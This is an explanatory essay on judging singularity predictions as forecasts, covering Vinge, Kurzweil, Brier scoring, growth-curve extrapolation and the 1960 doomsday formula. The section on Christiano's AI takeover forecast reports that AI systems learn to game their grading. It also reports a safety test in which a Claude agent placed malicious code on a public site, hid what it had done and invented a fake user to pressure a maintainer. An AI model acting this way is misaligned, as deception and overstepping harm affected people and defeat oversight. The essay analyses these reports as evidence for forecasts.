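# Singularity predictions as forecasts, and how to weigh utopian, apocalyptic and sceptical futures

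## What a singularity is, and the three kinds of future in dispute

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change, usually through artificial intelligence (AI), becomes so fast or so deep that it transforms human affairs. The idea goes back to mathematicians of the 1950s. Science-fiction writers took it up in the 1980s, and the heads of AI companies now use the word in interviews. In December 2026 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said on a podcast that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders noted in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026) that the event has no agreed measurable threshold and no set date. Some people who expect it look forward to abundance and very long lives, while others fear human extinction. Many philosophers and economists doubt that it will happen.

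### Three senses of the word

Much of the dispute arises because "singularity" has several meanings. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the assumptions behind AI predictions, mentions at least nine overlapping theories. Three are enough for most purposes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, distinguished them in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and gave each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

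Accelerating change is the mildest version of the singularity idea. On this view, people use today's tools to make tomorrow's, so the pace of invention rises, and the last fifty years are a poor guide to how much the next fifty will bring. In the strong form of this view, progress also follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, where a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If so, a forecaster can work out fairly precisely when AI and other inventions will arrive.

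The singularity as a horizon is a claim about prediction. Humans have been the most intelligent beings on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and the claim is that the future becomes different in kind once something more intelligent shapes events. The strong version is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because to know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. The chess comparison gives this version limited support, since a spectator who cannot guess a single move can still predict, with some confidence, who will win.

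In an intelligence explosion, AI systems design better AI systems, which design still better ones, and their abilities grow rapidly. This would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The core claim is that smarter minds would be better at making smarter minds. The stronger claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If the average is 0.9, the process dies out after about ten improvements, including the first. If it is 1.1, the process keeps growing until it reaches physical limits.

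Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The forecaster is then predicting what the horizon supposedly hides, and also assuming that progress keeps its old pace after much faster minds have taken over the design work. Evidence for one sense of "singularity" therefore does not automatically support another. Decades of steady hardware improvement, for instance, are weak evidence about whether AI can improve itself.

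In mathematics, a singularity is roughly a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Ordinary exponential growth never reaches one, because something that doubles every two years is finite at every date. But if the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), says that a loop of AI improving AI could in principle produce it, but that in finite natural systems friction typically slows such growth long before the infinite point and bends the curve into an S. People now use "singularity" for the outcome of any very rapid rise of AI, whether or not it involves a mathematical singularity.

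### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

This idea predates the computer. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" based on the rate at which coal extraction doubled. He later extended it to thought, and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, as Fisher and Severini recount.

The word "singularity" comes from Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about ever-accelerating technology, which "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Later writers often print the sentence as von Neumann's own words, but it is Ulam's summary of the conversation. Ulam also wrote that von Neumann's guesses about the political events before the Second World War were mostly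 right, but that he thought a new calamity was extremely likely soon after the war, and none came.

The idea of an explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) said that a machine good enough to design a better machine would set off an "explosion", after which machines would handle all the problems of science. He thought the result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that it was important to give the machines the aim of serving people. His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), begins with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

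Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, gave the singularity its name and the idea that we can't see past it. In January 1983 he wrote in the magazine *Omni* that creating intelligences greater than our own would bring history to a point as "impenetrable as the knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole. He was thinking partly of his own work as a novelist, and said that a writer who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction includes the passage in its *Singularity* entry, along with a 2001 interview in which Vinge explained how he differed from von Neumann. Vinge thought the fundamental cause was technology making something smarter than humans, rather than the advance of technology in general.

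A decade later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) linked the horizon to Good's intelligence explosion and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. AI was only one of the four routes he described. Large computer networks might also "wake up", people might merge with their computers, or biologists might improve the human brain.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership and shifted the emphasis back to acceleration, which he formulated as a "law of accelerating returns". *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), describes the singularity as a period of change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He says growth will stay finite but will look like a rupture in history to unenhanced humans. According to Penguin's summary of his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity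 is Nearer*, AI will pass human intelligence by the end of this decade and people will connect their brains directly to it by 2045.

### Three futures, two questions

In a utopian future, the singularity goes very well. Kurzweil's account illustrates this well, although he calls the coming epoch "neither utopian nor dystopian". In it, small machines turn cheap raw materials into almost any physical product, and people live as long as they want, which he distinguishes from living for ever.

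An apocalyptic future is a singularity that ends in catastrophe. Vinge counted physical extinction as one possibility, and perhaps not the scariest. He imagined minds of roughly human ability working as components inside much larger intelligences. Some would only process signals, while others would be very human-like but so single-mindedly dedicated that today they would be put in a mental hospital. None would be flesh and blood, but they might be the closest thing to people that remained.

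In a sceptical future no singularity occurs. Vinge (2007) sketched one in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, although he still thought a singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. In his sketch, programmers never learn to exploit more powerful hardware. Large software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it, demand for better chips dries up, and Moore's law stops even though physics may allow further progress. In 2040, elderly nerds are still waiting for the singularity. Vinge thought a return to nuclear confrontation was very plausible in such a future. A sceptical future could still bring technological change. Genewein and colleagues mention the possibility, defended by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, that AI proves to be a "normal technology", no more disruptive than the internet or the smartphone.

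These futures differ on whether a transformation will come at all and whether it would be good or bad. Utopians and apocalyptics agree that it is coming but disagree about whether it will be good. Fisher and Severini complain that public debate tends to skip the question of whether it is coming. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a short statement warning of extinction from AI, signed by many eminent researchers. Less than two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited it as a warning from "scientists and experts", although experts were deeply divided over whether AI would transform society at all. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural-network pioneer who signed the statement, has attributed the difference between hope and fear largely to temperament, and has said that he is "mildly depressed".

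Fisher and Severini divide those who debate whether the transformation will come into transformationalists and sceptics, and divide each camp by how much its members claim to know. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable. Vinge is the main example. He argued that a singularity will happen if it can, because any country that forbids an advance in automation only ensures that someone else gets it first. Weak transformationalists think the change is likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom said it depends on current technological trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, both of which he considered probable but not guaranteed.

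Weak sceptics accept that one can model technology over the long run but arrive at a slower or flatter curve. The main example is Theodore Modis, who supplied much of Kurzweil's data and holds that growth under competition always levels off. In a similar spirit, the economist John Quiggin joked in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026) that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is twenty years away.

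The strong sceptics doubt different things. The philosopher John Searle argued that a machine cannot have genuine intelligence. If he is right, and if a singularity requires genuine intelligence, then AI alone cannot bring one about. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI, doubted that anyone can usefully predict technology so far ahead. Anyone who shares that doubt has no basis for ruling a singularity out.

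### Credence, expected value and deep uncertainty

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Someone with a 20% credence that a parcel will arrive today should consider 20 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does.

The chance of a utopian or apocalyptic future depends on both how likely a singularity is and how it would turn out. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 40% chance of a singularity and that, if one comes, it has a 75% chance of going very well and a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe (leaving mixed outcomes aside). She then has a credence of 30% in a utopian future, 10% in an apocalyptic one and 60% in a sceptical one. If a good sceptical argument persuades her to lower the 40% to 8%, her credence in catastrophe falls to 2%, even though she has learned nothing about whether AI is dangerous.

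Expected value is the average result of a choice, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A raffle ticket with one chance in ten of winning $20 has an expected value of $2. At a price of $3, buyers lose $1 on average, although each ends up either $3 poorer or $17 richer.

Both calculations need defensible numbers. Deep uncertainty means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. A coastal town choosing the height of a sea wall to last until 2100 faces deep uncertainty if its engineers use rival models of melting ice and its residents disagree about what the old harbour is worth.

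Long-range AI forecasts quickly run into the same problem. Genewein and colleagues estimate how fast the effective computing power available to AI grows by multiplying three yearly factors, 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms. They round the product down to tenfold a year, which compounds to ten-billionfold over a decade. Without growth in spending, the increase is about fourfold a year, or roughly a millionfold over the decade, so one debatable assumption changes the result ten-thousandfold. They warn that when margins of error widen this fast, the mean or median prediction may be of little use to decision-makers.

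### AI in December 2026

In 2023, most people knew AI as a chatbot that wrote fluent text and often got things wrong. Genewein and colleagues list far greater achievements. AI systems have constructed a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. They have written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many in a form that a computer can check. They have translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and have found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Fisher and Severini quote a sceptical argument that the economist Daron Acemoglu made in 2024, that AI trained on human behaviour will not do better than humans. Results like these count heavily against it. Such work is also getting cheaper.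 If hardware and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace, a task that takes a billion dollars' worth of computing today will take just under a thousand dollars' worth in ten years. In the interview that Sanders reported, Altman wants limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself, because he is not very confident that full self-improvement would go well for people. The automation of AI research has only just begun, and nobody knows how far it can go before frictions slow it down.

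## What makes a statement about the singularity a forecast

People make several kinds of statement about the singularity, and each kind needs different support. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) define a prediction as anything that constrains our expectation of the future. That definition includes conditional statements, such as "if A happens, B will follow". It also includes denials, such as the claim that no one will build a perpetual-motion machine because energy is conserved.

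### Prophecy, prediction, forecast, projection, scenario and vision

Writers use these six words loosely. The automation of AI research can serve as an example of how they differ.

A prophecy rests on the speaker's authority or on a supposed destiny, as in "machines are destined to take over their makers' work". It has no date, and no observation could count against it. A prediction is a claim that something will happen, such as "AI will do most AI research by the end of 2030", and it can turn out false. A forecast also includes a probability, and defines the event and date clearly enough for someone to score it later. For example, a forecaster might give a 30% chance that AI systems will do more than half of the research work at the five largest AI companies by 31 December 2030, with a named panel to decide whether this has happened.

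A projection is a calculation of where a trend leads if it continues. If AI does a tenth of the research today and its share doubles every year, the share will pass half during the third year. The arithmetic is correct even if the share stops growing next month. The projection becomes a forecast only when somebody says how likely the trend is to continue.

A scenario describes one way the future could go. Armstrong and Sotala treat scenarios as conditional predictions, and cite the economist Robin Hanson's claim that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were cheap to run and easy to copy. Scenarios may contradict one another. In a 1998 reply to critics, Vinge admitted that his own were inconsistent when taken together, and called this natural. Forecasts are more constrained, since nobody can coherently assign a 70% probability to each of two mutually exclusive outcomes.

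A vision is a future that the speaker wants and hopes others will help to build. Kurzweil's picture of cheap abundance and very long lives is partly a vision. It may be a good reason to fund research, but its appeal does not make it more likely.

### Six tests

A good forecast has a defined event, a date, a probability and stated reasons. It could turn out to be wrong, and the forecaster revises it when new evidence appears.

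The predicted date depends heavily on how the event is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares two answers from a 2023 survey of AI experts. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Rewording a question about the same event could also move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

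A forecast has to give a calendar date, because a deadline like "within thirty years" moves each time someone repeats the prediction. The writer Charles Platt once complained to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had spent the last thirty years promising success within thirty years. Vinge accepted the point, so his 1993 essay gives the years 2005 and 2030.

When forecasters give their reasons, other people can find the assumption that a forecast depends on. Armstrong and Sotala do this with a sceptical argument by the philosopher John Lucas, who held that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise that a certain sentence about itself is true, while a human could. The argument assumes that a real program on a real computer behaves like a logically perfect formal system. Armstrong and Sotala replace Lucas's conclusion with a weaker one that observers could check, namely that self-reference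 will cause trouble for the programmers of advanced AI. Another sceptical result holds that no intelligence can do better than average in every possible circumstance, but this still allows a machine that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a simple way to score forecasts. Write the probability as p, and the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is

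(p − outcome)²

and lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 10% and another gives it 40%.

| | 10% forecaster | 40% forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 | (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 |
| It does not happen | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 | (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 |

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to announce the probability they believe. If you think an event has probability q and announce p, your expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. Without the square, someone who thought the probability was 60% would get the best expected score by announcing 100%.

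If the event happens, the forecaster who said 40% gets the better score, but the one who said 10% may still have been perfectly calibrated, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. If ten of 100 similar events happen, always saying 10% gives an average score of 0.09 and always saying 40% gives 0.18, where lower is better. If forty happen, the averages are 0.33 and 0.24. Nobody can make this comparison for a singularity, because it happens once or never.

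One outcome is still some evidence. The second forecaster gave the event four times the probability that the first did, so if it happens, an observer should shift trust towards the second by a factor of four. If it doesn't happen, the observer should shift trust towards the first, but only by a factor of 1.5 (0.9 against 0.6). To learn more, an observer has to see how the same people did on other questions, and Sarma and colleagues say the field has too few resolved forecasts for this.

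### Vinge, Kurzweil and Christiano

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" by late 2029. The table compares his statement with the best-known predicted dates for the singularity.

| | Event | Date | Probability | Reasons | Revision | Way to be wrong |
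|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence | Loose | 2005–2030 | None | Yes | Rechecked in 2010, unchanged | Yes, after 2030 |
| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test | Fairly clear | By 2029 | None | Yes | Unchanged | Yes |
| Kurzweil: the singularity | Vague | 2045 | None | Yes | Unchanged | Hardly |
| Christiano: AI takeover | Fairly clear | By November 2029 | About 50%, on a condition | Yes | Yes | In part |

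Vinge's window has real dates but no probability, only his remark that he would "be surprised" to be wrong. If that means 90% for the window, a miss would give a Brier score of 0.81. If it means 70%, the score would be 0.49. His main reason was the steady improvement of computer hardware, which he knew might not continue. At a 1992 workshop, most participants thought that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that the machines of the day fell short of it by a factor of ten billion. If the minority was right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips. This gave his forecast a useful early test. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) reported that hardware still seemed to be on track, and he kept the window.

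The weak point of Vinge's forecast is the event, because he gave no test for telling when a computer network, or a person merged with a computer, had become superhumanly intelligent. Hanson, who had organised the 1998 debate with Vinge's critics, concluded that by "singularity" Vinge just meant "big changes will come when we get superhumans", in a message that Lorrey (1998) quoted in *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*. In the debate, Vinge also ranked the outcomes as he would "if I were betting", with a very fast takeoff first and no singularity at all second. He gave no probabilities with this ranking, so the first two outcomes could have been at 90% and 5%, or at 30% and 29%.

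Armstrong and Sotala praise the form of Kurzweil's 2029 prediction, that a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. Anyone could check it as worded, although the length of the conversation and the choice of judges could still cause a dispute. His 2045 date for the singularity is much harder to check. According to Wikipedia's *Technological singularity*, Kurzweil reasoned that exponential growth would make all computers together more powerful than all human brains within a few decades. Somebody could measure that, but the singularity in his sense is only a period of very deep change, so believers and sceptics could look at the same world in 2046 and disagree about whether it had come.

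When Christiano joined the board in September, he wrote of "a meaningful risk" of losing control of AI "in the very near term", but gave no numbers (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). The November lectures were more specific. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports Christiano's definition of a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and controlling what happens on Earth, with anyone who wants to stop them as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. If development continues as fast as possible, Christiano puts the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip". He hopes the true chance is lower because governments may step in.

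A week later, in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he put the risk of a takeover over the next year at closer to 10% than to 1%, and at significantly more than 10% if developers go full speed ahead without precautions. These figures are consistent, because a constant risk of 21% a year gives about 50% over three years, and 21% is significantly more than 10%.

Christiano also gave reasons for his forecast. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports his worry that training rewards AI for high scores rather than real help, and that systems are learning to game the grading. In one safety test, a Claude agent put malicious code on a public site, then hid what it had done and invented a fake user to pressure the software's maintainer. This is good evidence that such systems can deceive people in pursuit of a task, but much weaker evidence that they could overpower a government,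 which the forecast also requires. To support that claim, Christiano relies on the speed of progress. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, says that hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a month helped change Christiano's mind.

Paul Christiano's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover has risen steeply. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, records his earlier figure as 22%, with no deadline. He now gives even odds within only three years, although this estimate assumes full speed and the earlier one did not.

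Christiano's forecast does less well on the last test. If governments slow AI down, the condition fails and nobody can score his 50% forecast. He wants them to slow it down, so his warning could succeed by preventing the event it describes. If a takeover does happen, few people will be able to credit him for the forecast. If development goes at full speed and nothing happens by November 2029, his score will be 0.25, the same as for a 50% forecast about a coin toss.

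### Predicting past a horizon

All of these statements are about whether and when something will arrive. Claims of utopia or doom are also about what happens afterwards, which should be unpredictable if the singularity is a horizon. Vinge's 1993 essay describes "an opaque wall across the future" and a point at which our models must be discarded, yet it also discusses human extinction, immortality and a golden age.

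If we take the wall literally, nothing we know now tells us how things go after the singularity, so neither optimists nor pessimists have evidence for their guesses. Nobody would have a reason to steer towards a good singularity, because nobody could tell which actions lead to one. We could still forecast the arrival date, because the evidence for that comes from before the singularity. We could also still have evidence for the sceptical future, in which there is no wall.

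Vinge did not hold the literal version for long, if he ever held it. In his 1998 reply, he claimed only that progress after superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Hanson had little objection to that, but he had objected to Vinge's comparison of people facing a superintelligence with goldfish facing people. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and already know a good deal about minds in general.

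The usual reply to the paradox is that we can foresee broad features of the future without foreseeing the details. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of Deep Blue, whose programmers could expect it to win without foreseeing its moves. But they could expect this only because they knew the program's goal, which they had set themselves, and because chess has fixed rules. Someone who watched a brilliant player without knowing whether the player was trying to win or lose could predict neither the moves nor the result.

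Physics supports some broad predictions about a superintelligence that require no knowledge of its goals. For example, it presumably cannot send signals faster than light. But such limits would hold in both a utopia and a catastrophe, so they do not help anyone judge which is more likely.

The reply therefore supports the claim that if a superintelligence has a certain goal and enough power, we should expect the world to move towards that goal. Whether the result is good depends on the goal, which people will largely settle before the horizon, when they build and train the system. Hinton told the Toronto audience that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are two very different things, and Christiano told Patel that any one of the existing methods for controlling superintelligence is at least as likely to fail as to work. Both are claims about today's methods, which researchers can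 test. A pessimist who argues from poor control over AI therefore has a stronger case than one who describes what the machines will do with the planet. An optimist needs evidence of good control before describing the abundance it would bring.

How well we can forecast events after the singularity also depends on the kind of mind that emerges. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running much faster, from "strong superhumanity", which thinks in ways that speed alone would never produce. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after the equivalent of a thousand years of a dog's life. A fast human-like mind would still have roughly human motives, which we have long experience of predicting. We have much less basis for forecasting what a strongly superhuman mind would do.

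### The case for dropping the concept

Some critics think that repairs of this kind are a waste of effort. A 2023 paper in *Philosophy & Technology* argues for giving up the concept of a singularity. It criticises the view that a singularity is likely to happen soon and that people should act to make it go well. The paper argues that "singularity" must have a literal sense, a metaphorical sense or no sense at all in these claims, and that each option creates a problem for that view.

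In the literal, mathematical sense, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite. The simple formula for water circling a drain gives infinite speed at the centre. No water moves infinitely fast, so the formula must break down there. In this sense, a technological singularity would probably also appear only in equations.

In the metaphorical sense, a singularity is a radical transformation caused by accelerating technology. One objection to predicting it is that the data do not settle whether the acceleration will continue, because the early part of a curve that will level off looks much like endless exponential growth. Another is that progress towards general intelligence may slow down, since each newly discovered component of intelligence needs its own research and has to work with all the others.

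The remaining option is that the word "singularity" is nonsense. Then the claim that a singularity will come soon has no meaning, and no observation could show it to be false. The author says that inventing new senses of the word to escape this is like Humpty Dumpty making words mean whatever he likes.

The literal part of the argument is sound but applies to few people, since even Kurzweil says that growth will stay finite. The metaphorical part is too weak to support its conclusion. If the data fit two hypotheses, we should be unsure which is true, but both remain meaningful, and later data can tell them apart because the curves eventually diverge. This part also targets forecasts from growth curves, whereas an intelligence explosion depends on whether AI can improve AI. It is fair to accuse people of talking nonsense if they will not say what would count as a singularity. In his essay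 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky similarly objects that nothing follows from an old definition of the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest.

The possibility that worries people would remain if we dropped the word "singularity". The author accepts that machines with superhuman intelligence might still arrive, and that society can plan for the effects of AI without the word.

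### Measurable substitutes

A forecaster can ask about something measurable, such as how much AI speeds up AI research. Sarma and colleagues consider this the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in ability. They suggest that planners revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research.

The 50% still needs a definition. Suppose that AI writes nearly all the code at a laboratory, while people choose every experiment and interpret the results. Research there is almost fully automated if measured by lines of code, but hardly automated at all if measured by decisions. The laboratories can measure this best, but Sarma and colleagues point out that competition and fear of regulation make each reluctant to publish figures alone. Outsiders would have to guess from indirect signs, which is much less reliable.

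Economic growth is easier to check, because governments already publish the numbers. At 3% a year, roughly the recent pace, the world economy doubles in about 23 years, while at 30% it would double in under three. The statement "World output will grow by more than 30% in some year before 2046" specifies an event and a date, so it needs only a probability to be a forecast. A sceptic and a believer could bet on it and settle the bet afterwards. But growth is a late signal, because a superintelligence might exist for some time before factories and power stations could respond, and a takeover might happen before the statistics were published.

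Both substitutes pass the tests that "the singularity" fails, but they cover less. They describe the period before a singularity, which Vinge in 2010 also thought more tractable than life afterwards. They don't cover whether the outcome will be good. And a laboratory could automate nine-tenths of its research and still see progress slow, if the remaining tenth delayed everything else.

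## Dates read off growth curves

Many of the best-known dates for a singularity come from extending a curve. A forecaster plots a quantity such as population or computing power against time, fits an equation to the points, and extends it into the future. Some equations reach infinity at a particular time, which is the predicted date. For equations that stay finite, the forecaster has to choose a threshold and calculate when the curve crosses it.

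Kurzweil's 2045 date comes from an exponential curve and depends on a threshold nobody knows exactly, the combined computing power of all human brains. Suppose computing power doubles every 18 months and a forecaster has underestimated the brain by a factor of 1,000. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so the threshold would be reached 15 years later than predicted. Even a large error about the brain therefore changes the date fairly little, as long as the doubling continues.

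Hyperbolic growth, with its ever-shorter doublings, reaches infinity at a finite date. One equation covers both kinds of growth:

dA/dt = 0.1 × A^p

Here A is the quantity, dA/dt is its increase per year, and p measures how strongly A's size affects its growth. A starts at 1. If p is 1, A grows at a constant 10% rate and never becomes infinite. If p is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as A grows, and A becomes infinite after 10/(p − 1) years.

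| p | A after 5 years | A after 10 years | A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | Never |
| 1.2 | 1.69 | 3.05 | After 50 years |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 4.00 | After 20 years |

After five years the highest of these curves is only 8% above the lowest, and errors of that size are common in historical data. A forecaster who can't distinguish p = 1.2 from p = 1.5 doesn't know whether the curve reaches infinity in 50 years or 20, and one who can't rule out p = 1 doesn't know whether it ever does.

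### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

The most famous date of this kind passed in November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, collected 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years and fitted this formula to them, where t is the year:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Because the exponent is very close to 1, the population roughly doubles each time the remaining time halves. With 67 years left in 1960, the next doubling would take about 34 years and the one after that about 17. An exponent near 1 corresponds to a p of about 2 in the equation above. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

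The fit gave late 2026, plus or minus 5.5 years. The population scientist Joel Cohen explained in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |

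The formula predicted population well for a generation. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms points out that in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday, the real population was still slightly above the formula's figure. DeGeurin (*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026) puts today's population at about 8.3 billion.

But the trend had broken long before 1994. On the hyperbola, the yearly growth rate has to keep rising, from 1.5% in 1960 to 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. The real rate peaked at about 2.1% in the late 1960s and then fell to around 1%. Because growth had been faster than the formula required, the total was ahead of the curve, which took about 25 years to catch up. Anyone who checked only the total during that time would have thought the formula still worked.

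### Why the trend held, and why it broke

Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, set out step by step a mechanism that the economist Michael Kremer proposed for the hyperbola. Technology limits how many people the world can feed, and more people means more inventors, so technology improves faster. If the population grows tenfold, its technology must also be about ten times as productive. Ten times as many inventors then improve that technology at ten times the former percentage rate. The absolute improvement each year is therefore a hundred times larger, and so is the yearly increase in population.

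This feedback depends on people turning extra output into extra children, and from the 1960s they increasingly stopped doing so. The global birth rate is now roughly half its 1960 level, according to Shendruk's *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026). An analysis covered in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) found that humanity is probably now having too few children to replace itself.

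Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing smaller families. This is true of the formula but unfair to the paper. Its subtitle makes the date conditional on the population growing as it had for two millennia, and it ends with a plea for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population steady. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that this would require halving the birth rate, to slightly more than two children per family. That is close to what happened, though mostly without the heavy taxes on large families they mentioned as one suggestion.

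TIME reported when von Foerster's paper came out that he did not really believe in an infinite population. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, argues that its larger point was that past data cannot predict a system that adapts and regulates itself. Von Foerster's paper plainly calls for population control, but this broader reading depends more on Rocha's knowledge of him.

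### What a good fit shows

The fit was evidence that population growth had been accelerating. If the fitted curve was right, that pattern had to end before about 2026, because no population can become infinite. The fit did not show whether famine, war or contraception would end it, so it could not show whether the change would be good or bad.

To support their date, von Foerster and colleagues wrote that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the evidence available in his day, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These margins, like the 5.5 years for their own forecast, allow for scatter in the data but not for the chance that population will stop growing by the same rule. Their narrowing as data accumulate is therefore not enough to show that the forecast was getting better. The group also ran the formula backwards for fun, which put the first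 human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

Choosing a slightly different curve can move the date by decades. Korotayev and Malkov fitted two kinds of hyperbola to world population and world economic output from the year 1 to 1973. For output, the simple hyperbola reaches infinity in 1987, and a version that squares the remaining time reaches it on 23 July 2005. For population, the same two kinds of curve give 2014 and 2065. All four curves explain more than 99.5% of the variation in the data. Long series that rise steeply at the end tend to produce fits this close, so a near-perfect fit is much weaker evidence than it sounds.

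The predicted date also depends on the period chosen. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) found that the data from 1700 to 2000 point to infinity in 2030, while the slower growth before 1700 pointed to 3130. A competent forecaster in 1690 would therefore have predicted a date eleven centuries later than the more recent data suggest. Yakovenko attributes the change of pace to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

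Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The United Nations' current figure is already higher, although he fitted the World Bank's slightly lower numbers. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the critical date at 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and the economy. They interpret this date as a transition to some new kind of behaviour, which they suggest may already have begun. A transition is more believable than infinity but much harder to refute.

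### Adams and Kurzweil

Henry Adams based his law of acceleration on coal output, which had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. In a 1909 essay he used the law to predict dates, assuming that the length of each phase of history, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. A mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, would be followed by an electrical phase of about 17 years and a last phase of about four, ending around 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the last phase would end in about 2025.

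Both dates have passed. The rule could never have been a law of nature, because its results depend on the unit of time. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but if the same period is written as 3,600 months, the square root is 60 months, or five years.

Kurzweil is more careful about individual technologies in his law of accelerating returns. In a passage quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he complains that people intuitively expect the rate of progress to stay the same, when it keeps rising. He accepts that any one technology follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, growing fast and then levelling off. But he argues that inventors find a successor before it levels off, as transistors succeeded vacuum tubes. Fisher and Severini describe the result as a cascade of S-curves, each steeper than the last, which together form an exponential.

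For computing, this is a reasonable summary of a century of experience. It is evidence that a successor will probably appear again, but it doesn't guarantee one. Kurzweil also extends the law back to the Big Bang and forward to a universe saturated with intelligence. The evidence for this extension is far weaker, because somebody has to decide which events in cosmic history count as milestones before plotting them.

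### Modis and the S-curve

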